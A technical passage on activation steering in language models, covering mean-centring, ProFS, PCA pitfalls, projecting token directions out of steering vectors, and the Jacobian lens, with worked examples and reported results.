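Some behaviours, such as writing a fantasy story, have no obvious opposite to use for negative examples, and averaging the hidden states on fantasy stories alone does not give a usable vector. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, had GPT-3.5 write 200 short stories in each of three genres (fantasy, science fiction and sport), averaged GPT-2 XL's hidden states on each set, and decoded the averages with the logit lens. At layer 29 of 48, the top five words were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful".

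The cause is the shared mean that also inflates cosine similarities. The researchers treat it as an offset and write each state as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

where $f$ is the direction for the behaviour, $\alpha_i$ is its strength in example $i$, $b$ is the offset and $v_i$ is everything particular to that example. Averaging many examples shrinks the $v_i$ towards zero and leaves $\alpha f + b$, with $\alpha$ the average strength. If $b$ is much longer than $\alpha f$, the logit lens mostly decodes $b$, and $b$ is the same for all three genres.

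Mean-centring estimates $b$ by averaging hidden states over a sample of ordinary training text, then subtracts it. After this subtraction, the fantasy vector at the same layer decoded to "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". The science fiction vector decoded to words including "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sport vector to words including "victorious" and "triumph".

The centred vectors also steered better. When GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments, a centred vector made from affectionate text lowered toxicity more than either its uncentred version or Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector. Centred genre vectors raised the frequency of words from the target genre.

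In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, centring raised average accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7% across six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Each steering vector was the average state at the end of prompts demonstrating a task, and accuracy measured how often adding the vector made the model perform that task without demonstrations.

Centring helped in most of GPT-J's layers. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where the offset was largest, but it did not, so the size of the offset cannot be used to choose a layer. The offset was also much smaller in the two Llama 2 models they examined than in GPT-J, which suggests that researchers should check a model's hidden states before assuming that centring will matter.

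Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, repeated the comparison on GPT-J, choosing the best layer and settings for each method:

| Task | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% |

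The gain again varies a lot by task. It is smaller for Postmus and Abreu's own method, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix instead of adding a vector. On the capitals task, centring raised that method's accuracy from 81.6% to 85.3%.

None of this is a reason to centre a difference in means. If every state contains the same offset $b$, then

$$(\bar{x}^+ + b) - (\bar{x}^- + b) = \bar{x}^+ - \bar{x}^-$$

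and subtracting $b$ from every state beforehand changes nothing. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why vectors like "Love" minus "Hate" work. The cancellation does require the same offset in both groups, which is another reason to read both at the same kind of position.

A related shortcut also turns out to be a difference in means. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes what to do when there are no matched negatives: subtract the average over the full dataset from the average over the examples that show the behaviour. If a fraction $\pi$ of the dataset shows it, the full average is $\pi\mu_+ + (1-\pi)\mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages with and without the behaviour, so

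$$\mu_+ - \mu_{\text{all}} = (1-\pi)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

This vector has the same direction as the ordinary difference in means but is shorter, so any token that is more common in the examples with the behaviour contaminates both vectors to the same degree.

Subtracting the average activation over unrelated text is riskier. The centred fantasy vector contains everything that separates GPT-3.5's fantasy stories from web pages, including the features of short stories in general. Subtracting the average over stories of many genres would remove more of these general features.

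### When the offset varies between examples

The algebra above assumes that every state contains the same amount of $b$. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, drop that assumption in ProFS, a method for making models less toxic. They model the states for a toxic sentence and its non-toxic partner as

$$x_i^+ = a_i^+ \mu + B f_i + \tilde{B}\tilde{f}_i + u_i^+$$
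$$x_i^- = a_i^- \mu + \tilde{B}\tilde{f}_i + u_i^-$$

Here $\mu$ is the average non-toxic state, $Bf_i$ is the toxic part, $\tilde{B}\tilde{f}_i$ is the context both sentences share, and $u_i$ is noise. In GPT-2 Medium, $\mu$ decodes to commas, "and", "the" and other frequent tokens.

Subtracting the two states removes the context but leaves $(a_i^+ - a_i^-)\mu$, because the two sentences need not contain the same amount of $\mu$. This remainder is large: the strongest direction in the raw differences is numerically equal to $\mu$. ProFS therefore works in three steps:

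1. Subtract the states in each pair, and project $\mu$ out of every difference.
2. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and apply a singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions that account for most of the total squared length. Keep the top $k$.
3. Remove those directions from the output matrices of the MLPs, from a middle layer upwards.

ProFS edits the weights and adds nothing while the model runs, but its first two steps could also supply a steering direction. In GPT-2 Medium, the top two directions decode to swear words and insults. The third and fourth decode to topics such as disclaimers and nations, so the context does not cancel completely in real pairs. The value of $k$ determines whether these topics are removed too, and Uppaal and colleagues warn that a poor choice can badly damage the model. They used $k = 2$ for GPT-2 and $k = 10$ for larger models.

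With 500 pairs, the edit lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 48.0% to 26.8%. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 32.5. Skipping the projection in the first step left the direction contaminated. This direction lowered toxicity much further, to 9.9%, and would have looked better on that measure alone, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model produced fragments of code and nonsense.

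ProFS is also almost unaffected by wrong labels. Swapping the toxic and non-toxic sentences in a pair reverses the sign of one row of the matrix, which leaves the directions found by the SVD unchanged. In the experiment, toxicity barely changed even with half the labels flipped. By contrast, flipping a fraction $q$ of the pairs multiplies the expected difference in means by $1-2q$, which is zero when half are flipped. However, the SVD does not determine which end of a direction is toxic, which must be known for steering but not for removing the direction.

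The gains were uneven across models. In OPT, with 6.7 billion parameters, toxicity fell only from 46.5% to 43.5%.

### How PCA can discard the behaviour

Principal component analysis (PCA) is similar to the SVD in ProFS, but it subtracts the average of the vectors before finding the direction along which they vary most. When the vectors are differences between positive and negative states, subtracting their average can remove the direction that represents the behaviour.

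bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, describes a case found in repeng, a library for computing steering vectors, and reported to its developers as issue 77. To build a vector for a single concept, bamdad kept the positive prompt fixed at "Tell me about oceans." and varied the negative prompt over a list of other words. Each difference is then $d_i = h^+ - h_i^-$, and their average is $\bar{d} = h^+ - \bar{h}^-$, which is the difference in means and the vector we want. PCA subtracts it:

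$$d_i - \bar{d} = -(h_i^- - \bar{h}^-)$$

The positive state no longer affects the result, which would be the same for oceans, volcanoes or anything else. At every layer, bamdad measured an absolute cosine of 1.000 between the PCA direction and the top direction of the negative examples alone.

PCA directions computed separately from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, while difference-in-means directions reached about 0.98. However, stability alone does not show that a vector is free of token identity, because a token that contaminates both halves will also give a stable vector.

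The report covers only the case with a fixed positive prompt, but the extra subtraction also removes the average contrast when the positive prompts vary. PCA can then find the behaviour only if the behaviour's strength varies between pairs more than anything else does. Leaving out the subtraction avoids this problem. Davarmanesh and colleagues describe their version of PCA without it, and its scores were within five percentage points of the difference-in-means scores for every kind of concept and at every position.

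Subtracting the average is the right choice in at least one design. *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast* discusses a method for finding a direction that represents whether a label is true. The method gives the model each text twice, once labelled "positive" and once "negative", so the label token contaminates the difference within every pair. Because each label is true for some texts and false for others, subtracting each label group's own average removes the label token's effect but keeps the information about whether the label is true. PCA on the differences then works almost as well as the original method.

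In the earlier example, suppose the differences are $(10, -10, 2)$ for half the texts and $(10, -10, -2)$ for the rest. Their average is $(10, -10, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0, 0, \pm 2)$, which contains only the behaviour. In the oceans case, the behaviour is the same in every difference, so subtracting the average removes it too. It is therefore worth checking, before applying PCA, whether the target varies between differences or is common to all of them.

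### Using other concepts to find what to remove

Balancing the data requires knowing what to balance. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to find unwanted directions without specifying them in advance, by looking at how hidden states vary in examples of other concepts. If fishing examples and dog-training examples both vary a lot along some direction, that direction probably has little to do with a target concept such as aging.

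The method averages the hidden states over all the tokens of a prompt. It then computes a mean $\mu_c$ for each concept $c$ and the mean of those means, $\mu_G$. The unfiltered steering vector for target concept $t$ is $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$. For each concept, the method also computes a scatter matrix, which records how far its examples spread from $\mu_G$ in every direction:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_i (h_{c,i} - \mu_G)(h_{c,i} - \mu_G)^\top$$

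It then subtracts the average scatter of the other concepts from that of the target:

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|N_t|}\sum_{c \in N_t} S_c$$

Here $N_t$ is the set of other concepts, and $r$ sets the weight on their scatter. The top $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ are the directions in which the target's examples spread most relative to the other concepts' examples. Projecting $\delta_t$ onto these directions gives the final steering vector.

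Xenos and colleagues tested whether this removes contamination by deliberately introducing some. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topics by their hidden states. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mixture of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. A language model gave the steered text a combined score from 0 to 2 for how well the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English.

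The unfiltered vector scored 0.565 with the natural mixture and 0.306 with the skewed data, a fall of 46%. Its cosine with the planted topic direction was 0.849 with the skewed data, so about 72% of its squared length lay along the topic. The filtered vector scored 0.543 with the skewed data, which was 88% of its own score with the natural mixture. Its cosine with the topic direction was 0.071, so about 0.5% of its squared length lay along the topic.

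The researchers also projected the topic direction out of the unfiltered vector, using topic labels that the filter did not use. This scored 0.583, so the filter achieved about 86% of the improvement gained by removing the topic direction with labels.

This is the best evidence among these methods that contamination causes poor steering, because the researchers controlled the contamination and measured both the vector and the output. But the contamination they planted was a topic, and a token that always accompanies the target concept would be harder to remove. Suppose every example of the target ends in A and every example of the other concepts ends in B. The other concepts then hardly vary along the line between A and B, while the target's examples all lie far from $\mu_G$ along it. The filter therefore treats this line as characteristic of the target. With ten other concepts, and ignoring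 other variation along the line, $A_t$ favours it unless $r$ exceeds 100. The filter can identify a nuisance only if examples of other concepts vary along it, so the tokens still need to be matched.

On ordinary data, the method also beat six other steering methods in all twelve combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, filtering added 0.28 to 0.36 points to a plain difference in means and 0.17 to 0.19 to $\delta_t$. The plain difference does worse than $\delta_t$ there even though a constant offset cancels in both, presumably because it compares the target with a single neutral group instead of an average over many concepts.

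Some of the advantage comes from tuning. The researchers chose $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept, and using $k = 32$ and $r = 1$ for all concepts lowered the AxBench scores by 0.14 to 0.19. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better than steering on that benchmark.

The filtered vectors still decode to specific output tokens. For a concept about dates in programming, the plain difference in means for Qwen3-8B decoded to "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while the filtered vector decoded to fragments of date-handling code such as "=datetime" and ".strftime". The filtered vector is clearly closer to the concept, but it could be changing what the model writes about or just raising the scores of those tokens. Neither contrast nor centring can distinguish these effects when the tokens are part of the target.

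## Removing output-token directions from a steering vector

Contrast and centring cannot cancel a token that always accompanies the target behaviour, but we can subtract that token's direction from the finished steering vector. The unembedding gives the direction that raises each token's score at the last layer, and removing it takes one line of algebra. It is harder to decide which tokens to remove and to tell whether the vector works without them.

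### The projection

Let $v$ be the steering vector and $u$ the direction that raises one token's score. Then

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\, u$$

is at right angles to $u$. Adding $v'$ to the last hidden state leaves $h \cdot u$ unchanged, and the token's score depends on that product. The token's probability can still change, because the scores of other tokens do.

To remove $k$ tokens at once, stack their directions as the rows of a matrix $U$ and compute

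$$v' = v - U^\top (U U^\top)^{-1} U v$$

The inverse corrects for overlap between the token directions. Subtracting each token's projection separately works only if the directions are at right angles. Suppose $v = (5, 0, 3)$, and two related tokens have the directions $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. The vector raises their scores by 5 and 4. The formula gives $(0, 0, 3)$, which affects neither score. Separate subtraction gives $(-3.2, -2.4, 3)$, which lowers the scores by 3.2 and 4. Variants of one word, such as "Imagine" and "imagine", are likely to overlap. If two directions are almost identical, the inverse becomes numerically unstable, and taking the SVD of $U$ and ignoring the directions with the smallest singular values is safer.

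The direction $u$ is usually not the raw row of $W_U$. The final normalisation multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned number, its gain. If $g$ is the list of gains and $w_t$ the row for token $t$, a model with RMSNorm computes the score

$$w_t \cdot \frac{g \odot h}{\text{rms}(h)} = \frac{(g \odot w_t) \cdot h}{\text{rms}(h)}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\text{rms}(h)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $h$. In the residual stream, the token's direction is therefore $g \odot w_t$. (With LayerNorm, we also have to subtract the mean of its entries.) The raw row is correct only for vectors taken after the final normalisation, or if the software has already multiplied the gain into $W_U$, as the TransformerLens library does by default.

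*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.81 between the raw row and the row scaled by the gain in Gemma 3 4B. If a steering vector pointed exactly along the scaled row, projecting out the raw row would leave $1 - 0.81^2$, or 34%, of its effect on the token's score.

### Why we cannot remove every token

Projecting out every token direction in the unembedding would normally remove the whole steering vector. Gemma-2-9B has about 256,000 tokens, but its hidden states have only 3,584 dimensions. Every vector in that space is a weighted sum of any 3,584 linearly independent token directions, and a trained unembedding normally contains that many. The same happens in two dimensions with the tokens $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, where any two span the plane.

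We can write any vector, including one for honesty or one drawn at random, as a sum of token directions, so a steering vector has no fixed "token part". We can say how much of it is token content only after we specify which tokens we mean.

One option is to list the tokens whose directions we want to remove. We can find candidates with the logit lens, which shows the tokens the vector raises most, and add words that obviously belong to the contrasting prompts. The other option is to remove the leading singular directions of the unembedding. We subtract the average row from every row, since raising all scores equally doesn't change the probabilities, and take the SVD. The first $k$ right singular vectors are the directions along which token scores differ most across the vocabulary. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $B_k$, the cleaned vector is $v - B_k B_k^\top v$.

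This second method needs no word list, but it removes everything in those $k$ directions, whether or not it relates to tokens, and it can miss a troublesome token whose row lies mostly outside them. Even a random vector of $d$ numbers loses $k/d$ of its squared length on average when any $k$ directions are removed, which is 2.8% for 100 directions in Gemma-2-9B and 28% for 1,000. Only a loss well above that suggests that the vector favours those directions.

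### Reweighting tokens with the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use the unembedding differently, to change how we measure angles. They represent a concept by the difference between two tokens' unembedding rows, such as "queen" minus "king" for male to female. Two concepts are causally separable if either can vary without the other, like a monarch's sex and the word's language. After "Long live the", a male-to-female vector should raise "queen" relative to "king" without making the next word more likely to be French.

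Ordinary dot products do not guarantee this, because the rows of unrelated tokens can overlap. Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product under which separable concepts are at right angles, and Park and colleagues estimate it as

$$\langle x, y \rangle_C = x^\top \Sigma^{-1} y$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the rows over the vocabulary. If $\gamma_W$ is the token difference for concept $W$, the vector to add to the last hidden state is $\Sigma^{-1}\gamma_W$.

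Suppose the rows have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Let concept $W$ have the token difference $(10, 1)$ and concept $Z$ the difference $(10, -1)$. Adding $(10, 1)$ to the hidden state changes the score gap for $W$ by $100 + 1 = 101$ and the gap for $Z$ by $100 - 1 = 99$. Adding the reweighted vector, $(0.1, 1)$, changes the gap for $W$ by $1 + 1 = 2$ and the gap for $Z$ by $1 - 1 = 0$.

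The causal inner product shrinks the directions along which all tokens vary a lot, which can remove a side effect on another concept's tokens. It doesn't delete any direction, though. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an invertible change of coordinates, in which a matrix $A$ multiplies the token rows and its inverse transpose multiplies the hidden states. This keeps every score the same, up to a constant shared by all tokens. The causal inner product also doesn't separate behaviour from tokens, since a vector built from token differences already consists of token content.

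*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes multiplying token rows by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. Hidden states and the vectors we add to them, such as a difference in means, need to be multiplied by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ instead, which stretches the directions that matter most for token scores. The squared length of a steering vector $v$ in these coordinates is $v^\top \Sigma v$. This is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the score changes that $v$ causes directly, so it is a reasonable measure of token content when we have no particular tokens in mind. Multiplying the steering vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ would shrink its token content, but the theory doesn't justify this.

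The theory also covers only concepts that can be defined by pairs of single tokens, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) makes clear in restating it. No such pair captures refusing a request or explaining by analogy. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the near-orthogonality that Park and colleagues report also appears almost everywhere, including between concepts that should be related. A small causal inner product between two directions is therefore weak evidence that they are separate.

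### The vector that repeated "Imagine"

*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) gives the clearest report of a token contaminating a steering vector. To make models explain things by analogy, Xu computed a difference in means at the last prompt token from 600 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair asked for an analogy and the other for a literal explanation, for instance in technical terms. Adding the vector with a coefficient of 1 made Gemma-2-9B compare how two computers open a connection to knocking on a door, but with a coefficient of 2 the model wrote "imagine" over and over.

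Xu found that the direction for "Imagine" made up about 10% of the vector in Gemma and 8% in Llama 3.1 8B, followed by smaller shares for "think", "analogy", "like", "similar" and "metaphor". Projecting the tokens out had these effects at a coefficient of 2:

| Model | "Imagine" without steering | Original vector | Cleaned vector | Reduction given by Xu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–2 | 37–40 | 3–6 | 92% |
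| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–1 | 4 | 1 | 75% |

The Gemma result is large, although those ranges allow anything from 84% to 93%, and 92% is near the favourable end. The Llama result is a difference of three words.

A small token component can cause a sudden collapse because probabilities depend exponentially on scores. If a coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of "Imagine" against some other word by 20, a coefficient of 2 multiplies them by 400. Xu also added the vector at every position, so it kept raising the score of "Imagine" after the model had written the word.

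Removing the tokens shortened the vector by only 1–5%, and Xu concludes that the direction is mostly about meaning. The arithmetic does not support this. If the vector has a cosine of $c$ with the token direction, projection leaves a length of $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times the original. A 5% shortening gives

$$c = \sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.31$$

Removing a token's direction from a steering vector can shorten the vector very little even when the vector points noticeably towards that token. A 1% shortening corresponds to a cosine of 0.14 between the two, whereas two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

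The paper's "10% of the norm" is harder to reconcile with the 3–5% shortening Xu reports for late layers. If the 10.27% for Gemma is a cosine, removing "Imagine" shortens the vector by only 0.5%. If it is a share of squared length, the cosine is 0.32 and the vector shortens by 5.3%, which is slightly above the reported range but closer to it. The second reading also makes the token component about three times as large, so anyone reporting such a share should say which measure they used.

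Xu's formula for several tokens also sums their separate projections, so it can subtract too much when the tokens' directions overlap. If it does, some of the fall in "Imagine" could come from the edited vector lowering that token's score. Comparing the formula's result with the exact projection would show whether this happens.

The vector did not need its "Imagine" component to produce analogies. At coefficients of 0.5 to 1, the original and cleaned vectors worked about equally well. The cleaned vector could still produce "Imagine" where the word was appropriate. With a coefficient of 1, it made Gemma-2-2B begin an explanation of sound with "Imagine you're on a train". Later layers can evidently still make a token more likely after we remove its direction from the vector.

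But even with the cleaned vector, overall text quality in the Gemma-2 models peaked at a coefficient of 1 and fell sharply from 1.5 upwards. At 3 and above, the model could start repeating "Okay" or "picture" instead. Either other tokens also contaminated the vector or the edit was too large, and counting one word cannot show which.

### Splitting a tool-choice vector

Wu and colleagues tested each part of a vector separately. They studied how models choose between tools such as `send_email` and `play_music`. Using two requests for each of 15 tools, they computed the steering vector from one tool to another as the difference in mean activations at the last prompt token. The prompt already contained the opening of the tool call, so the next token was the first token of a tool's name. This makes isolation hard because choosing a tool is almost the same as producing that token.

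They split each vector into a part along the target tool's first token and a remainder at right angles to it. The token part had 7–17% of the vector's norm. This share is unambiguously a cosine, so it corresponds to 0.5–3% of the squared length, and removing the token part shortens the vector by at most about 1.5%. They then added each part at the last layer, first at its own length and then lengthened to match the whole vector. The table gives the percentage of 30 pairs in which the model switched to the target tool:

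| Model | Whole vector | Token part | Token part, lengthened | Remainder | Remainder, lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97% | 0% | 100% | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 93% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 7% | 93% | 17% | 17% |

Without rescaling, each part has little effect alone, but together they nearly always switch the tool. This is probably because the new tool's score must overtake the old one's. The token part raises the new score, and the remainder, which still contains the old tool's direction, lowers the old score, but either change alone can be too small. In a related run with a larger coefficient, the remainder switched 30% of pairs in Gemma and 20% in Llama. It switched none after Wu and colleagues removed the first-token directions of all 15 tools.

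Lengthening multiplies the token part by 6 to 14, so the lengthened part's success shows only that a strong enough push towards a token makes the model output that token. The small component in the original vector may not have been enough to do so.

Depth changes the picture completely. In a larger test, Wu and colleagues gave every tool a name with a different first token and tried 210 ordered pairs of tools, using requests that had not gone into the vectors. They removed the difference between the two tools' token directions and restored the vector to its original length. They also steered with the token difference alone, at the same length. The last three columns count the pairs that switched:

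| Model | Depth | Cosine with token difference | Steering vector | Token difference removed | Token difference alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% | 0.05 | 108 | 101 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 0.15 | 170 | 101 | 203 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 0.13 | 187 | 1 | 210 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69% | 0.10 | 123 | 103 | 69 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80% | 0.16 | 183 | 147 | 175 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 0.25 | 188 | 2 | 210 |
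| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 0.02 | 63 | 60 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 0.11 | 160 | 130 | 197 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0.21 | 165 | 1 | 210 |

At the last layer of Gemma, the token component has a cosine of only 0.13 with the steering vector, and removing it without restoring the length would shorten the vector by less than 1%. Yet removing it reduces the switches from 187 to 1. At 70% depth, a slightly larger component accounts for well under half of the switches. The size of a token component is therefore a poor predictor of how much the vector depends on it, and measuring that dependence requires steering with the component removed.

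Steering at the last layer has no advantage over forcing the target tool's first token. On the original tool names, steering switched 120 pairs in Gemma, 148 in Qwen and 126 in Llama, while forcing the token switched 137, 165 and 159. In the middle layers, removing the first-token directions of all 15 tools from the vector preserved 92–100% of the switches.

This does not prove that the middle-layer vector contains no information about token identity. Projection removes what the unembedding would read directly, but a middle layer may encode the coming token in other directions, which later layers then convert. The Jacobian lens is meant to carry the token directions back through those layers. There is some reason to suspect that the vector still encodes the token, because four of the original tools had names starting with "get", and steering the middle layers at the usual strength almost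 never switched a request from one of these tools to another. We would expect this failure if the vector mostly encoded the first token of the name.

Wu and colleagues also have evidence for the opposite view. They built vectors with the original names, then replaced the names in the prompt with synonyms that began with different tokens. At the layers where steering had most outperformed the token difference, the old vectors produced the right new name in 44 of 210 pairs in Gemma, 13 in Qwen and 27 in Llama, compared with 2, 1 and 4 for random vectors. None of the outputs started with the old name's first word. Vectors rebuilt with the new names succeeded in 126, 132 and 60 pairs.

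If we take these as rough proportions, between a tenth and just under half of the middle-layer effect remains when the token changes. The rest depends on the names in some way that projecting out their output directions did not reveal.

### When the token does the work

In the "Imagine" case, the token was an accident of the prompts, but sometimes a vector favours a token because the token helps. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector at one layer, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They repeated this for each layer. They used no contrasting prompts, so a mismatch between prompts could not have put a token into the vector.

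In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14% to 29%, about half the gain from training the whole model. The vector was most closely aligned with the token "To", with a cosine of 0.37, and mainly raised that token's probability at the start of the answer. Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10–11 points, roughly three quarters of the vector's gain.

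This vector works mostly through the token "To". Projecting out that token's direction would probably remove much of the benefit, although the researchers did not test this. The experiment also shows that a steering vector can do well on a benchmark while containing little that could be called a "reasoning direction", since one word of text produces most of the same improvement.

The result for Llama 3.1 8B shows why a low cosine is not reassuring. Its last-layer vector had a cosine of at most 0.12 with any token, and its favourites were variants of "Step" and "final". Adding "Step" to the prompt nevertheless improved the model. When the model always chose its most probable token, the word worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbed later steps of the answer. (Both cosines use the raw unembedding rows, so including the gain could change them.)

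Token promotion explains less one layer earlier. In Qwen, the vector trained at the second-to-last layer raised accuracy to 37%. When Sinii and colleagues sent it past the final layer straight to the unembedding, its performance fell to about that of the last-layer vector. Most of the additional gain came through the final layer's MLP. The vector still promoted "To" at the start, but it also made the model more likely to write "calculations" where it would have written "solution", and to begin comments in Python code. These are also changes in token scores, but they vary with the context. The effect of a vector added at the last layer can vary with context only through the scores that are already there.

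### Steering vectors that transfer through token vectors

If steering vectors work by making certain tokens more likely, a map between two models' token vectors should also transfer steering vectors between them. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) applied this idea to a steering matrix that acts on word embeddings. It fitted a linear map between two models' embeddings and used that map to transfer the matrix from GPT-2 Large to other models.

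Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, did the same for ordinary steering vectors. They took the unembedding rows of 100,000 tokens in two models with the same tokenizer and used least squares to find the matrix $M$ that best maps one set to the other. Given a vector $v$ for the first model, they added $Mv$ to the hidden states of the second. They tested seven behaviours in Llama 3 models, including refusal and corrigibility. In most cases, vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models affected the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own vectors did. A toxicity vector also transferred between sizes of GPT-2.

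Lee and colleagues explain this by token promotion, in which adding a token's row at an earlier layer can still raise that token's score at the last one. The tokens nearest to the vectors fit this explanation. For myopia (here, preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), they included "straightforward" and "simpler", and for the reversed vector they included "wait" and "delay". For toxicity, they included swear words.

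The explanation works for toxicity, because lowering the scores of swear words directly makes the text less toxic. But it cannot fully account for the Llama behaviours, which were tested on Panickssery and colleagues' two-choice questions with the answers in shuffled order. Raising the score of "wait" does not help a model choose between two letters. For the vector to favour the patient answer, later layers have to use it together with the question.

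The successful transfer shows that the two models arrange other information in a similar way relative to their tokens. It does not show that the vectors consist of token content, because the token rows span the whole space and a map fitted to them applies to every vector, whatever it represents. To test whether the tokens matter, one could project the nearest token directions out of the vector before transferring it and check whether it still produces the behaviour.

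### Contamination or mechanism

Whether token content is contamination depends on the vector's purpose, the layer and the coefficient. "Imagine" is a natural way to begin an analogy, so making it slightly more likely is harmless and may be useful, but doubling the strength of the same component ruins the text. At the last layer, the component for the first token of a tool's name is not contamination, because the vector selects the tool by making that token more likely.

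The test is to remove the token component, restore the vector to its original length, and steer again with the same coefficient. If the behaviour remains and an unwanted effect disappears, the token component was causing that effect and wasn't needed for the behaviour. If the behaviour disappears, the vector was producing it by promoting the token, and it is simpler to raise that token's score directly or write the word into the prompt. If nothing changes, the component was irrelevant at that layer, even if the token direction had a high cosine similarity with the steering vector.

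For behaviours that no particular word defines, such as refusal or honesty, a steering vector's dependence on a token is a problem even when the vector scores well. A refusal vector that stops working once the direction for "Sorry" is removed was mostly changing how replies begin, and we should not expect it to work in another language or format. Removing the token direction from such a vector will not leave a cleaner refusal direction, so it is better to compute a new vector at an earlier layer, from examples in which refusals begin in many different ways.

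## Correcting for later layers with the Jacobian lens

A token's unembedding row is the right direction for promoting that token only at the last layer. Twenty layers earlier, adding the row for "Sorry" may barely raise its score, because the later layers transform whatever we add. To steer towards a token from a middle layer, or to remove it from a vector built there, we need the direction that later layers turn into that token's row. The Jacobian lens estimates this direction. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

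### From the final score back to a middle layer

Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$, $h_L$ the last hidden state and $w_t$ the unembedding row of token $t$. If we add a small vector $\delta$ to $h_\ell$, the last state changes by about $K\delta$, where $K = \partial h_L / \partial h_\ell$ is the Jacobian. This is a square matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which number $i$ of the last state changes with number $j$ of the middle one. Leaving the final normalisation aside, the token's score changes by

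$$w_t \cdot (K\delta) = (K^\top w_t) \cdot \delta$$

For a given length of $\delta$, the change is largest when $\delta$ points along $K^\top w_t$. This is the direction to add, and it generally differs from $w_t$.

$K$ also differs from prompt to prompt, because the later layers are nonlinear. The Jacobian lens uses an average instead:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\, p,\, p' \ge p}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right]$$

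Here $p$ is the position of the change and $p'$ is the same position or a later one, so the average includes effects on words the model has yet to write. Each token then has one direction per layer, $v_t = J_\ell^\top w_t$, called its J-lens vector. We can also use $J_\ell$ to read a hidden state:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

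The gain of the final normalisation affects these directions too. *J-Comm* (2026), which uses them to pass information between models, multiplies each unembedding row by the gain before applying $J_\ell^\top$, then scales the result to length 1.

The correction is large. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average cosine between a token's J-lens vector and its logit-lens direction is near zero in the first third of the network, reaches about 0.7 at 58% of the depth and approaches 1 in the last few layers. If a steering vector points exactly along $v_t$ at a layer where the cosine is 0.7, projecting out the unembedding row leaves about half of the vector's effect on the token's score. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues' tool-choice vectors kept working in the middle layers after the researchers removed the raw token directions.

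### An example with two tokens

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the unembedding rows for "spider" and "been" are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. At a middle layer, the state is $h = (1, 2)$. The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1 and "been" a score of 2, so "been" ranks first.

Now suppose that the later layers, on average, add the second number to the first and halve the second:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (3, 1)$$

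The Jacobian lens names "spider", by 3 to 1. The two J-lens vectors are $(1, 1)$ for "spider" and $(0, 0.5)$ for "been".

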